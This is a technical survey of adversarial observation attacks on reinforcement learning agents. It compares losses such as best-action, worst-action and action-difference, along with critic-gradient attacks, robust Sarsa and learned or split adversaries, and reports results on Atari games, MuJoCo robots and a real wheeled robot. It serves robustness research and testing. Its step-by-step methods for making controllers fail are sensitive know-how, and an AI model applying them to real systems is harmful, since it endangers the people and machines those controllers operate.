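Reward clipping may have made the worst-action loss less effective against the DQN. Sun and colleagues clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 during training, a common practice on Atari, so the network's Q-values don't reflect the difference between a large reward and a small one. In a game with rewards of different sizes, the action with the lowest Q-value may not be the one that loses the most points. Clipping can't explain the result in Pong, where every reward is already 1 or −1.

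Wang found nearly the opposite ranking. He attacked PPO agents in three games, using seven steps of PGD and a budget of four brightness levels (about 0.016). That budget is at least three times the largest in the previous comparison. Each score is an average over five trained agents and 2,500 episodes.

| Game | No attack | Best-action | Least likely action | Wang's cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
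| Boxing | 99.4 | 11.2 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Space Invaders | 2,836 | 133 | 68 | 63 |
| Carnival | 4,387 | 766 | 524 | 542 |

The best-action loss did the least damage in all three games. The fourth column is Wang's version of the worst-action loss. PPO has no Q-values, so he relied on the softmax relation and targeted the action to which the policy gave the lowest probability. The experiment therefore does not test whether real Q-values would have helped the attack. All three attacks also nearly disabled the agents, so any differences between them could only be small.

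The size of the budget may explain much of the disagreement. A small budget may be enough to reach the second-best action but not the worst one, as in the small example. Training agents to resist perturbations makes every action harder to reach, and results on such agents fit this explanation. Wang tested three kinds of these agents in each game, and the best-action loss did more damage than the least-likely-action loss in seven of the nine cases.

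Sun and colleagues also attacked several such agents, this time with 30 steps of PGD for every loss, which made the computation equal. One of them, a DQN, scored 39,102 in RoadRunner without an attack. With a budget of 3/255, the best-action loss cut its score to 9,808 and the action-difference loss cut it to 18,994. The worst-action loss did not lower the score (39,866), although random noise alone cut it to 23,766. The worst-action attack apparently used its whole budget pushing the DQN towards an action that it could not make the DQN choose.

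The budget does not explain everything, because the ordinary RoadRunner DQN was far more vulnerable to the worst-action loss with a budget of only 0.0005. Its score under that attack had a mean of 5,765 and a standard deviation of 12,331, so the attack must have failed in some episodes. The two groups of experiments also used different games and training algorithms.

To estimate how much reward an agent could lose, a tester should therefore run attacks with several losses and report the lowest score. Even that score may be too high, because these attacks are all myopic. In the same comparison by Sun and colleagues, a learned adversary that plans ahead reduced the reward of all 13 agents more than attacks using any of the three losses did.

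### Objectives from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has both refined the action-difference loss and combined it with estimates of reward. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, replace the KL divergence with the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap. For discrete actions, it is

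$$-\ln \sum_a \sqrt{\pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, \pi(a \mid s)}$$

They argue that an attack on one sampled action misses the rest of the distribution, because the agent can often choose a similar action that works just as well. The method applies to discrete actions, but they tested it only on navigation tasks with continuous actions. In one of these tasks, it lowered the reward more than attacks using the KL divergence and two other distances.

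Using a different distance does not help the attacker identify which changes lose the most reward. In the small policy with $\epsilon = 2.1$, the Bhattacharyya distance is 0.37 for the perturbation that makes the agent stay, 0.13 for the one that raises its probability of moving up, and 0.09 for the one that makes it move down. The KL divergence gives the same misleading order.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues attacked a DreamerV3 agent that controls a simulated walking figure. The action-difference attack produced a KL divergence of 0.753 but cut the reward by only 1.84%, from 952 to 935. Another attack, which used one fixed perturbation throughout, produced a divergence of 1.000, a third larger, but cut the reward by 23.25%, more than twelve times as much. These actions are continuous, so the results do not transfer directly to Atari, but they show that a substantial change in a policy's actions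 can reduce its reward very little.

*SAJA* (2025), a paper on attacking teams of agents, combines the two kinds of objective in a loss that includes both a Q-value and the distance between the clean and perturbed actions. The distance is included so that the attack still has a useful direction when the Q-value estimates are poor. To support this choice, the paper compares four attacks and finds that those that changed the actions more also left the team with less reward. But two of the four altered the actions directly as well as the observations, so the comparison is weak evidence about observation attacks.

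*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* uses the advantages of actions to account for how much reward they lose. The attacker first trains networks to estimate these advantages from recorded data. Another model then generates each perturbation from the estimates and the preceding states, actions and perturbations.

The right loss also depends on which harm the attacker wants to cause. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that must earn reward while keeping a safety cost low, and notes that the action-difference loss ignores both. Two of its comparison attacks use the agents' own critics, one to maximise the predicted safety cost and the other to maximise the predicted reward. Raising the reward would be pointless in Pong, but it can be harmful when agents earn more by taking risks.

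## Policies with continuous actions

An attack on one step of an Atari agent succeeds when it makes the agent choose a different action. A robot's action is a vector of torques, and nearly every change to the observation changes the torques slightly. If a knee motor applies 0.501 units of torque instead of 0.500, the robot keeps walking as before. The attacker therefore has to consider how much the torques change and in which direction.

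The self-label has a continuous counterpart, but a much less useful one. A PPO policy draws its torques from a Gaussian, so the most probable action is the mean, $\mu(s)$. If the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is the same for every observation, treating the mean as the correct action gives the loss

$$-\log \pi(\mu(s) \mid \hat{s}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big) + \text{constant}$$

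Apart from the constant, this loss is a squared distance between the clean mean and the perturbed one. It rises whether the new torques are dangerous, harmless or better than the old ones.

### A robot with two joints

Suppose a robot stands on one leg, with one motor in its shoulder and another in its ankle. It observes the load on its toe, $s_1$, and on its heel, $s_2$, each relative to the sensor's average reading. The policy sets the shoulder torque to $2(s_1 + s_2)$ and the ankle torque to $s_1 - s_2$. When the load is greater on the toe than on the heel, the robot is leaning forward, and the ankle torque keeps it from falling.

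The clean observation is (0.3, −0.2), which gives a shoulder torque of 0.2 and an ankle torque of 0.5. The robot falls if the ankle torque drops below 0.35, while the shoulder torque only swings an arm. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, the attacker's most extreme options are these four:

| Change to toe, heel | Change in shoulder, ankle torque | New ankle torque | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, +0.1 | +0.4, 0 | 0.5 | stands |
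| −0.1, −0.1 | −0.4, 0 | 0.5 | stands |
| +0.1, −0.1 | 0, +0.2 | 0.7 | stands |
| −0.1, +0.1 | 0, −0.2 | 0.3 | falls |

The largest possible change in the action is harmless, and a change half that size makes the robot fall.

### Following the gradient of a critic

DDPG trains a critic that estimates $Q(s, a)$ for any vector of torques, so an attacker can use it to search for harmful ones:

$$\min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} Q(s, \pi(\hat{s}))$$

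The critic's first argument is the true state, because the reward and the next state depend on it. The perturbed observation affects the critic's output only by changing the action. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the observation is therefore the product of the critic's derivative with respect to the action and the policy's derivative with respect to the observation.

In the example, suppose that each extra unit of shoulder torque lowers the Q-value by 1 and each extra unit of ankle torque raises it by 50. The gradient with respect to the observation is then

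$$\big(2 \times (-1) + 50,\; 2 \times (-1) - 50\big) = (48, -52)$$

Stepping against the signs lowers the toe reading and raises the heel reading. The ankle torque drops to 0.3, and the robot falls.

Pattanaik and colleagues, who proposed the attack, differentiated $Q(s, \pi(s))$ with respect to both appearances of $s$, which adds the term $\partial Q / \partial s$ to the gradient. This term measures how much worse off the robot would be if it really were in a different state, but the attacker can change only the observation, not the true state. Zhang and colleagues removed the term by holding the first argument at the true state, and found that the corrected attack was more successful.

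The term can reverse the attack. Leaning further forward is dangerous, so suppose that $\partial Q / \partial s = (-60, 60)$. Adding this to the correct gradient gives (−12, 8). The attacker then raises the toe reading and lowers the heel reading, so the robot appears to lean further forward and the policy responds with more ankle torque. Pattanaik and colleagues searched over step sizes, but all the candidates lay along a single direction, so the search could not correct an attack that pointed the wrong way. They compared attacks only on tasks with discrete actions, and used the DDPG version only for training.

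Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, reached the corrected form from another direction, by writing down the attacker's own decision problem. Let $\chi$ be the rule by which the attacker picks observations, and $\pi \circ \chi$ the policy that results when the agent acts on them. If the policy is deterministic, the attacker's expected return from showing $\hat{s}$ in state $s$ is

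$$-Q^{\pi \circ \chi}(s, \pi(\hat{s}))$$

The first argument of the Q-function is again the true state. But the Q-value here is for the policy under continued attack, whereas a critic from ordinary training estimates the return if the agent acts normally from the next step on. The critic attack is therefore myopic even when the critic is accurate.

Recent work still holds the first argument fixed. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* attacks a policy that controls HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The policy is trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), another algorithm that trains a Q-critic. The attacker treats the critic's observation as a constant, backpropagates through the actor alone, and takes one step of fixed $\ell_2$ length.

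The attacker needs the policy's parameters and a Q-critic. A robot does not need its critic after training, so a copy of its software may not include one. The attack can also fail when the critic is available. DDPG trains the actor to choose actions that the critic values highly, so if training has fully succeeded and the torques are within their limits, the critic's gradient with respect to the action is zero at the clean action. The attacker then has no direction for the first step and must start from a slightly perturbed observation. An inaccurate critic may also give the wrong direction.

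PPO and TRPO estimate only $V(s)$ and do not train a Q-critic. As with A3C, an observation with a low $V(\hat{s})$ need not lead to a bad action, because the robot is still in $s$. In the example, the observation with the lowest value, (0.4, −0.3), exaggerates the forward lean. The policy then applies an ankle torque of 0.7, and the robot stands.

### Moving the action as far as possible

The action-difference attack needs no critic. For Gaussian policies with $m$ torques, the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed distributions is

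$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \frac{|\hat{\Sigma}|}{|\Sigma|} + \mathrm{tr}\big(\hat{\Sigma}^{-1}\Sigma\big) + (\hat{\mu} - \mu)^\top \hat{\Sigma}^{-1} (\hat{\mu} - \mu) - m\right]$$

where the hats mark the values at $\hat{s}$. If the covariance does not depend on the observation, $\hat{\Sigma} = \Sigma$. The logarithm is then zero, the trace equals $m$ and cancels the last term, and the attacker's problem becomes

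$$\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)$$

This is the continuous self-label loss without the constant and the factor of one half. The best-action and action-difference losses therefore give the same attack here, although they can rank perturbations differently for an Atari agent. The attacker again needs to start with random noise, and swapping the two distributions does not remove this need, because the distance is the same in both directions. For DDPG, which has no covariance matrix, Zhang and colleagues use the ordinary squared distance between the two actions.

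The attacker needs only the policy's parameters, with no access to rewards or the environment, but the attack does not account for what the new action does. Suppose both torques in the example have a standard deviation of 0.2. Moving the shoulder torque by 0.4 gives a KL divergence of 2.0, and moving the ankle torque by 0.2 gives 0.5, so the attack swings the arm. PGD can still reach the corner that causes the fall, because it is a local maximum, but only about 8% of random starting directions lead there.

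The covariance can sometimes direct the attack to a vulnerable joint. If the standard deviation were 0.4 for the shoulder and 0.1 for the ankle, the two divergences would swap, and the attack would target the ankle. Training might well produce such a difference, since random noise in the ankle reduces reward more than noise in the shoulder. Even so, an ankle torque of 0.7, which is safe, would give the same loss as one of 0.3, which is unsafe.

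The theory behind the attack also has to be adjusted for deterministic policies. Zhang and colleagues bound the damage an attacker can do using the total variation distance, which jumps to its maximum as soon as a deterministic action changes, whether by 0.001 or by 1. They therefore treat the policy as if it added Gaussian noise to its actions, which makes the distance grow gradually. Russo and Proutiere prove a similar bound and argue from it that smooth policies, such as those DDPG tends to produce, should resist attacks better. Their bound uses the same distance, so it does not cover deterministic policies with continuous actions, and only their experiments support the claim for DDPG.

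### Fitting a new critic to the policy

An attacker without a usable critic can train one. The policy stays fixed during an attack, so its Q-values are a fixed target, and Sarsa, an old reinforcement learning algorithm, can estimate them from records of the policy's behaviour. The name lists the data it uses: state, action, reward, next state and next action. Zhang and colleagues added a smoothness penalty and called the result the robust Sarsa attack. The critic minimises

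$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i, a'_i) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a} \in B(a_i)} \big[Q(s_i, \hat{a}) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2$$

The first sum makes each estimate agree with the reward and the estimate one step later. The second penalises the critic if a small change in the action, for example 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, can greatly change its estimate. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Once the critic is trained, the attacker follows the gradient of $Q(s, \pi(\hat{s}))$ as before.

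The penalty is used because the critic is also a neural network and has its own adversarial examples. An attacker who follows its gradient may find torques that the critic wrongly rates as terrible but that do no harm. The penalty makes the critic smoother, so this is less likely. On a standard PPO policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an attack with an unpenalised Sarsa critic left a reward of 2,757, while the robust version left 779. On the two-legged Walker2d, the rewards were 2,225 and 914. On Humanoid, however, the unpenalised critic did more damage, leaving a reward of 716 compared with 1,036 for the robust version, perhaps because the penalty had also smoothed away real differences between actions.

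The attacker needs the policy's parameters and records of its states, actions and rewards, usually collected by running it in a simulator. A PPO policy samples its actions, so the critic's training data includes some variety of actions. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. Unless the attacker adds noise, the data doesn't show what a different torque would have done there, and the critic has to generalise from other states.

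### What Walker2d shows about weak attacks

Zhang and colleagues ran these attacks on PPO policies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The $\ell_\infty$ budget on normalised observations was 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for the other two robots. Each figure is one trained agent's average reward over 50 episodes.

| Attack on standard PPO | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
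| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Critic, minimising $V(\hat{s})$ | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| Action-difference | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |

Robust Sarsa reduced the Walker2d policy's reward by 80%. With the same budget, noise, the critic attack and the action-difference attack each reduced it by no more than 3.3%. These three attacks missed the perturbations that hurt the policy, so testing with them alone would have made it look robust. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the reward the policy earns under it is only an upper limit on what it would earn under the worst attack.

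The action-difference attack's success on another task would not have warned a tester that it was weak on Walker2d. On Humanoid, it was almost as damaging as robust Sarsa, but on Walker2d it did no better than random noise. It may have mostly caused large, harmless changes in Walker2d's torques, as in the two-joint example, but the experiment did not measure this.

The comparison slightly favours robust Sarsa, because Zhang and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ and kept the critic that led to the lowest reward. The critic row is also a poor test of critic attacks in general. They had no Q-critic, so they had to minimise $V(\hat{s})$, which did less damage than noise on Walker2d.

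Their DDPG results, with the same kinds of attack but a real Q-critic, are a better test:

| Attack on standard DDPG | Ant | Hopper | Inverted Pendulum | Reacher | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,487 | 3,302 | 1,000 | −4.4 | 1,870 |
| Random noise | 1,473 | 3,086 | 1,000 | −8.7 | 1,828 |
| Critic, minimising $Q(s, \pi(\hat{s}))$ | 187 | 2,504 | 1,000 | −24.4 | 1,301 |
| Action-difference | 180 | 2,745 | 1,000 | −27.7 | 1,564 |
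| Robust Sarsa | 336 | 606 | 92 | −21.7 | 959 |

The Q-critic attack did more damage than noise in four of the five tasks. The action-difference attack was strongest on Ant and Reacher, and robust Sarsa was strongest on the other three. Inverted Pendulum is an even starker case than Walker2d. The policy kept a perfect score of 1,000 under noise and two gradient attacks, but fell to 92 under robust Sarsa. Sarsa without the smoothness penalty also left the score at 1,000, so the drop depended on the penalty.

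Combining the objectives does not guarantee a successful attack either. Zhang and colleagues also tried a weighted sum of the robust Sarsa and action-difference losses. It was the strongest attack on the PPO policy for Humanoid, lowering its reward to 884, but it left the DDPG policy for Inverted Pendulum with a reward of 1,000.

### Attacks on robots in 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks mostly keep these objectives and change other parts of the attack. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested a PPO policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot with twelve controlled joints, in simulation. They compared their attack with attacks from image classification that pushed the policy away from its own clean action, with a budget of 0.125. On flat ground, the reward was 0.975 without an attack, 0.932 under FGSM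 and 0.831 under PGD. The strongest of the eight gradient attacks reduced it to 0.777, and their own attack, which learns from the return where to use the budget, reduced it to 0.623.

The gradient attacks ranked differently from task to task. A version of PGD that raises the KL divergence was the weakest of the eight on hilly ground, leaving 0.858 of an original 0.920. On ground with obstacles it was the second strongest, leaving 0.590 of 0.881. But each figure is an average over only ten episodes that often varied widely, so chance could explain these changes in rank.

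*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attacks a real wheeled robot that drives round an indoor track. The robot's policy receives 130 numbers, 128 of which summarise the camera image, and sets the throttle and steering. The attacker changes each of these numbers by up to 0.1, so they must already have access to the robot's perception software.

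With access to the policy's gradients, the action-difference attack drove the robot off the track in all five attempts, while an attack on the critic did so in only three of ten. The policy had no Q-critic, so the second attack used a critic that estimates a state's future safety cost. This attack has the same flaw as minimising $V(\hat{s})$. Fan and colleagues report that the critic was nearly flat within the budget and that following its gradient mainly reduced the throttle. Random noise never drove the robot off the track. Almost any large steering error is harmful on a narrow track, which may be why the size of the change in action was a good enough guide to harm here.

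Direction mattered more once the attacker lost access to the policy. Fan and colleagues built a replacement for the critic from recordings of safe driving and practice in a matching environment. A substitute policy predicts the action, a learned model predicts the next observation from that action, and a third network scores how unlike safe driving the result is:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \hat{c}\big(f(o, \tilde{\pi}(o + \delta))\big)$$

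Here $o$ is the clean observation, $\tilde{\pi}$ the substitute policy, $f$ the prediction model and $\hat{c}$ the score. The prediction model receives the clean observation for the same reason that a critic must receive the true state. This attack took the robot off the track in 17 of 19 attempts, compared with 10 of 25 for two action-difference attacks that used the same substitute policy. The two kinds of objective had done about equally well when the attacker had the real policy's gradients.

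The simulated experiments by Fan and colleagues also show that reward can be the wrong measure of harm. On a driving task, their attack raised the average safety cost per episode, which counts the steps spent speeding, from 0.01 to 11.93, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. The safety cost per episode can also mislead, because on one drone task, larger attack budgets made the drone break the safety limit more often per step but also ended most episodes early, so the total cost per episode fell.

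## From single steps to whole episodes

An attacker who follows a critic's gradient, or who lowers the probability of the policy's preferred action, chooses each perturbation as if it were the last. The resulting attack can be much weaker than the perturbation budget allows.

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a corner with three ways to the customer. If nobody interferes after the corner, the main road, which it would normally take, is worth 10, a canal path is worth 8, and a detour through a car park is worth 6. The attacker has the budget to make the robot take any of them. A myopic attacker sends the robot through the car park because it has the lowest value, reducing the value from 10 to 6. But on the canal path, a second perturbation can make the robot swerve into the water, which carries a penalty of 100. An attacker who plans ahead therefore picks the canal path, although it looks like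 the milder attack, and leaves the robot with 8 − 100 = −92.

### The attacker's decision process

Finding the best series of perturbations is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Russo and Proutiere and Zhang and colleagues both wrote it down as a Markov decision process. The victim's policy stays fixed during the attack, so for the attacker it is just another part of the environment. The process has these parts:

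- The state is the true state $s$, which the attacker can see.
- The attacker's action is the perturbed observation $\hat{s}$, which must come from the allowed set $B(s)$.
- The next state is $s'$ with probability $\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a)$. The victim reacts to what it sees, and the environment responds from the true state.
- The attacker's reward is $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, r(s, a)$, the negative of the victim's expected reward.

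The optimal policy in this process is the strongest possible attack. Let $\tilde{V}(s)$ be the victim's value under it. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow:

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \Big[ r(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, \tilde{V}(s') \Big]$$

This equation has a minimum over observations where an agent's own Bellman equation has a maximum over actions. The myopic attacker minimises the same expression but with the normal value $V(s')$ in place of $\tilde{V}(s')$. On the canal path, $V$ is 8 and $\tilde{V}$ is −92.

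To solve the equation, the attacker starts with any guess for $\tilde{V}$, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the new guess, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues prove that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge. In the example, the first pass finds the −92 on the canal path and the second carries it back to the corner. The method must try every allowed observation in every state, which is easy on a small grid but infeasible with images.

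A best attack always exists and doesn't need to be random, because the attacker's problem is a Markov decision process, which always has an optimal policy that picks one action per state. This assumes that the victim's action depends only on its current observation. If the victim has a memory, the best perturbation also depends on the memory's contents, so the attacker's state has to include them. An Atari agent's stack of frames counts as a memory if the attacker can alter only the newest frame, because the stack still contains frames altered earlier.

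The victim does not have to be a neural network. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and −1 at each trap. Its policy is a lookup table with the best move for every square, so without an attacker it always reaches the goal. An attacker who can shift its observed position by one square can make it walk into a trap repeatedly. An optimal policy can have adversarial examples because the right move may differ between two neighbouring squares, whereas a classifier that labelled every image correctly would have none, as long as the attacker's budget was too small to change the correct label.

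### Deriving the bound on lost value

Zhang and colleagues prove the theorem that motivates the action-difference loss. It bounds the damage from any attack, planned or not, in terms of how far the attacker can shift the action probabilities. Russo and Proutiere prove a similar bound with a shorter argument.

Let $\tau$ be the largest total variation distance that any allowed perturbation causes in any state, $R$ the largest reward in absolute size, and $\|V\|$ the largest normal value in absolute size. Let $D$ be the most that the attack can cost in any state. The loss $V(s) - \tilde{V}(s)$ has two parts:

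1. The attacker changes the current action, and everything afterwards is normal. This changes the expectation of $r + \gamma V(s')$, which is never larger in size than $R + \gamma \|V\|$. Shifting a share $\tau$ of the probability changes such an expectation by at most $2\tau(R + \gamma\|V\|)$.
2. The later steps are under attack too. From the next state on, that costs at most $D$, which is worth $\gamma D$ now.

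So $D \le 2\tau(R + \gamma\|V\|) + \gamma D$, and solving for $D$ gives

$$D \le \frac{2\tau}{1 - \gamma}\,\big(R + \gamma \|V\|\big)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 1$, values can reach 100, so the bound is $20{,}000\,\tau$. This is close to Zhang and colleagues' $19{,}802\,\tau$, and just as uninformative unless $\tau$ is below about 1%. For a DQN, $\tau$ is 0 if no perturbation can change any action and 1 otherwise, so either bound is informative only for a DQN whose actions the attacker cannot change.

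The constant is so large because it multiplies the largest loss a single wrong action can cause, about 200, by an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ steps. In some environments, the actual loss comes close to the bound. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, but one action it normally never takes leads to a state where it loses 1 per step forever. If the attacker can give that action a probability of 0.1% at every step, the agent's value falls from 100 to 81.8, a loss of 18.2. Zhang and colleagues' bound is 19.8. In most tasks an agent can recover from most mistakes, and the bound is then far too pessimistic. Improving it would require knowing which mistakes are irreversible, and action probabilities don't contain that information.

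### How much planning adds

Russo and Proutiere compared planned and single-step attacks on a grid of 36 squares, which is small enough to solve exactly. The agent loses 1 per step until it reaches one of two opposite corners, and the attacker can shift its observed position by one square. The best-action attack kept the agent from ever reaching a corner from 10 of the 34 starting squares. The worst-action attack did so from 26, and the planned attack from 27. On this grid, almost all of the improvement came from targeting the worst action, and planning added one square.

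The gap was much wider in standard control tasks. Russo and Proutiere trained the attacker with DDPG because a perturbation is a list of real numbers, like the torques DDPG was designed for. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.05, the learned attack cut the return of a DQN in Mountain Car by 49.9%, compared with 14.5% for a gradient attack on the worst-action loss. For a DDPG policy that lands a simulated spacecraft, the learned attack cut the return by 17.9%, while the gradient attack did not reduce it.

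The control tasks don't show how much of the gap between the two attacks is due to planning, because the attacks also differ in other ways. A learned adversary discovers the effects of its perturbations from real rewards, while the gradient attack relies on the victim's own estimates. With continuous actions, the gradient attack may also have followed the faulty gradient of the original critic attack, which can push in the wrong direction.

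The gradient is still useful in a learned attack. An attacker that starts with random perturbations wastes many episodes, so Russo and Proutiere sometimes pushed its exploration along the gradient that promotes the victim's least likely action, pushing harder in states where the victim clearly preferred one action. In Mountain Car, the agent scores −1 per step and averaged −103 without an attack. The gradient attack alone lowered the average to −135, a learned adversary with random exploration lowered it to −163, and one with gradient-guided exploration lowered it to −174. They add that the improvement depends heavily on the settings.

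### Training the attacker directly

The simplest learned adversary is a second neural network. The version by Zhang and colleagues works as follows:

1. The adversary network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation.
2. The program adds it to the state and clips the result to the allowed set.
3. The victim acts on the perturbed observation.
4. The adversary receives the negative of the victim's reward, and PPO updates its weights.

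This attack is black-box in the sense that the attacker never needs the victim's gradients or parameters. But it requires the true state, the reward at every step, and enough access to run the victim for a very large number of steps.

Direct training works well when observations are short lists of numbers. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes for standard PPO policies. The $\ell_\infty$ budgets are 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the other two. The last row gives results for a method by Sun and colleagues that splits the attack into two parts.

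| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Action-difference | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
| Direct training | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| Split | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

The directly trained adversary makes the four-legged Ant run the wrong way, so Ant keeps losing reward until the episode ends and its total is negative. Under robust Sarsa, Ant more or less stops, and its reward is close to zero. Robust Sarsa also learns from real rewards, but it fits its critic to the victim's normal behaviour, so it has no estimate of how a perturbation affects reward when more perturbations will follow.

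Zhang and colleagues tried many settings for both robust Sarsa and direct training, and reported the lowest reward for each. The figures therefore come from a long search against one particular victim. That suits a worst-case test, but an attacker with limited access should expect to do less damage.

### Splitting the attack into a planner and a targeted step

Direct training fails when the observation is an image. For a Pong agent, the adversary would have to choose 28,224 numbers at every step and learn which of them mattered from an occasional lost point. Yet those numbers affect the game only by changing which of six joystick actions the victim chooses.

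Sun and colleagues use this to shrink the problem. A planner, which they call the director, looks at the true state and names the action that the victim should take. A second component, the actor, then searches for an allowed perturbation that brings this about. For a victim that always takes its top action, the actor solves

$$\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \Big( \pi(\hat{a} \mid \hat{s}) - \max_{a \neq \hat{a}} \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \Big)$$

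where $\hat{a}$ is the action that the director named. This is a targeted attack of the kind that researchers use on classifiers, with $\hat{a}$ as the target class, and it needs no learning. Only the director learns, by reinforcement learning with the negative of the victim's reward, and it has six choices instead of 28,224 numbers to set.

If the victim samples its actions, the director chooses a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far in that direction as the budget allows. With continuous actions, the director chooses a list of torques, and the actor brings the victim's output as close to that list as possible.

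Sun and colleagues prove that the split produces the strongest possible attack if the director and the actor both solve their problems exactly. In practice neither does, but the split also helps with a weakness of the worst-action loss, which can use its whole budget on an action that no allowed perturbation can make the policy take. When the director chooses such an action, the policy loses little reward, so the director learns to choose another.

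On Atari, Sun and colleagues gave both kinds of learned adversary the same number of training steps. The perturbation budget against the Pong DQN was 0.0002, about a twentieth of one brightness level, so rounding pixels to whole brightness levels would erase the perturbations.

| Agent | No attack | Best-action, with momentum | Direct training | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
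| DQN, RoadRunner | 46,278 | 15,823 | 43,615 | 0 |
| DQN, Alien | 1,623 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| A2C, Pong | 20 | −11 | 20 | −13 |

Direct training barely worked, and in Alien the agent scored slightly more under attack than without one. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the number of training steps, so a much longer run might have found a good attack. The split attack brought the Pong DQN to −21, the lowest possible score. In the last two rows, the best-action attack, which does not plan ahead, came within a few points of the split attack, so a tester who skipped the learned adversary would have missed very little.

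The split also helped most where observations have many more values than actions. In Ant, which has 111 observed values and eight torques, the split attack reduced the victim's reward far more than direct training did. In HalfCheetah, which has only 17 observed values, direct training did slightly better, though the difference is about as large as the variation between episodes. The split attack needs the victim's parameters for the actor's step, so an attacker without them has to train directly or use a substitute policy.

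### Choosing when to attack

An attacker who can perturb only a few steps has to decide which ones. The attacker's decision process handles this if its state also records how many perturbations are left. With $k$ left, the victim's value becomes

$$\tilde{V}_k(s) = \min\Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[r + \gamma \tilde{V}_k(s')\big],\ \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})}\big[r + \gamma \tilde{V}_{k-1}(s')\big] \Big\}$$

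The first term is the result of waiting, and the second is the result of attacking now. $\tilde{V}_0$ is the normal value $V$. When the robot is at the corner, an attacker with two perturbations should use the first to send it along the canal. An attacker with only one would have none left to push the robot into the water, so the car park becomes the best choice. A myopic attack is therefore optimal when the attacker has one perturbation and has to use it now.

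Researchers have mostly used simpler rules. Kos and Song attacked their A3C agent in Pong only when its value output for the clean frame was above 1.4, reasoning that the agent was then close to scoring. This took about 120 perturbations per episode and was much more effective than perturbing every tenth frame, which took about 125. In another test, they computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the nine frames in between, which worked as well as computing one for every frame. The weak result for perturbing every tenth frame therefore came from leaving the other frames clean.

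A high value is only a rough sign that a frame matters. If the ball has already passed the opponent, the agent's value is high but no action can lose the point. The difference between the best and worst Q-values would be a better guide. Lin and colleagues also attack only some of the steps, but they use the agent's action probabilities and attack when it strongly prefers one action over another.

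### Steering the agent towards a chosen goal

In this decision process, the attacker's reward need not be the negative of the victim's. Russo and Proutiere mention an attacker whose reward is the energy a controller uses, so the attacker makes the controller waste as much as possible. Lin and colleagues chose a state and perturbed a series of frames to bring the agent there by a set time. A reward given only in the chosen state can express that goal, and other rewards can express many other goals.

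Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, trained a network to make DQNs that play Pong pursue an attacker's reward. The network receives the frames and outputs a perturbation with a limited $\ell_2$ norm, which is added to the frames before the victim receives them. To train it, Tretschk and colleagues treat the two networks as a single DQN and train that on the attacker's reward in the usual way, with the victim's weights frozen. The attacker needs the victim's gradients during training, but afterwards only has to run the perturbing network once per frame.

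The attacker received a reward of 1 whenever the ball crossed the middle fifth of the opponent's line, and the victims began to pursue this goal without learning anything new. This is a fairly easy test, because the victims still had to beat the opponent to produce the attacker's reward, and the attack redirected a skill they already had. Making them pursue a goal that conflicts with winning could be harder.

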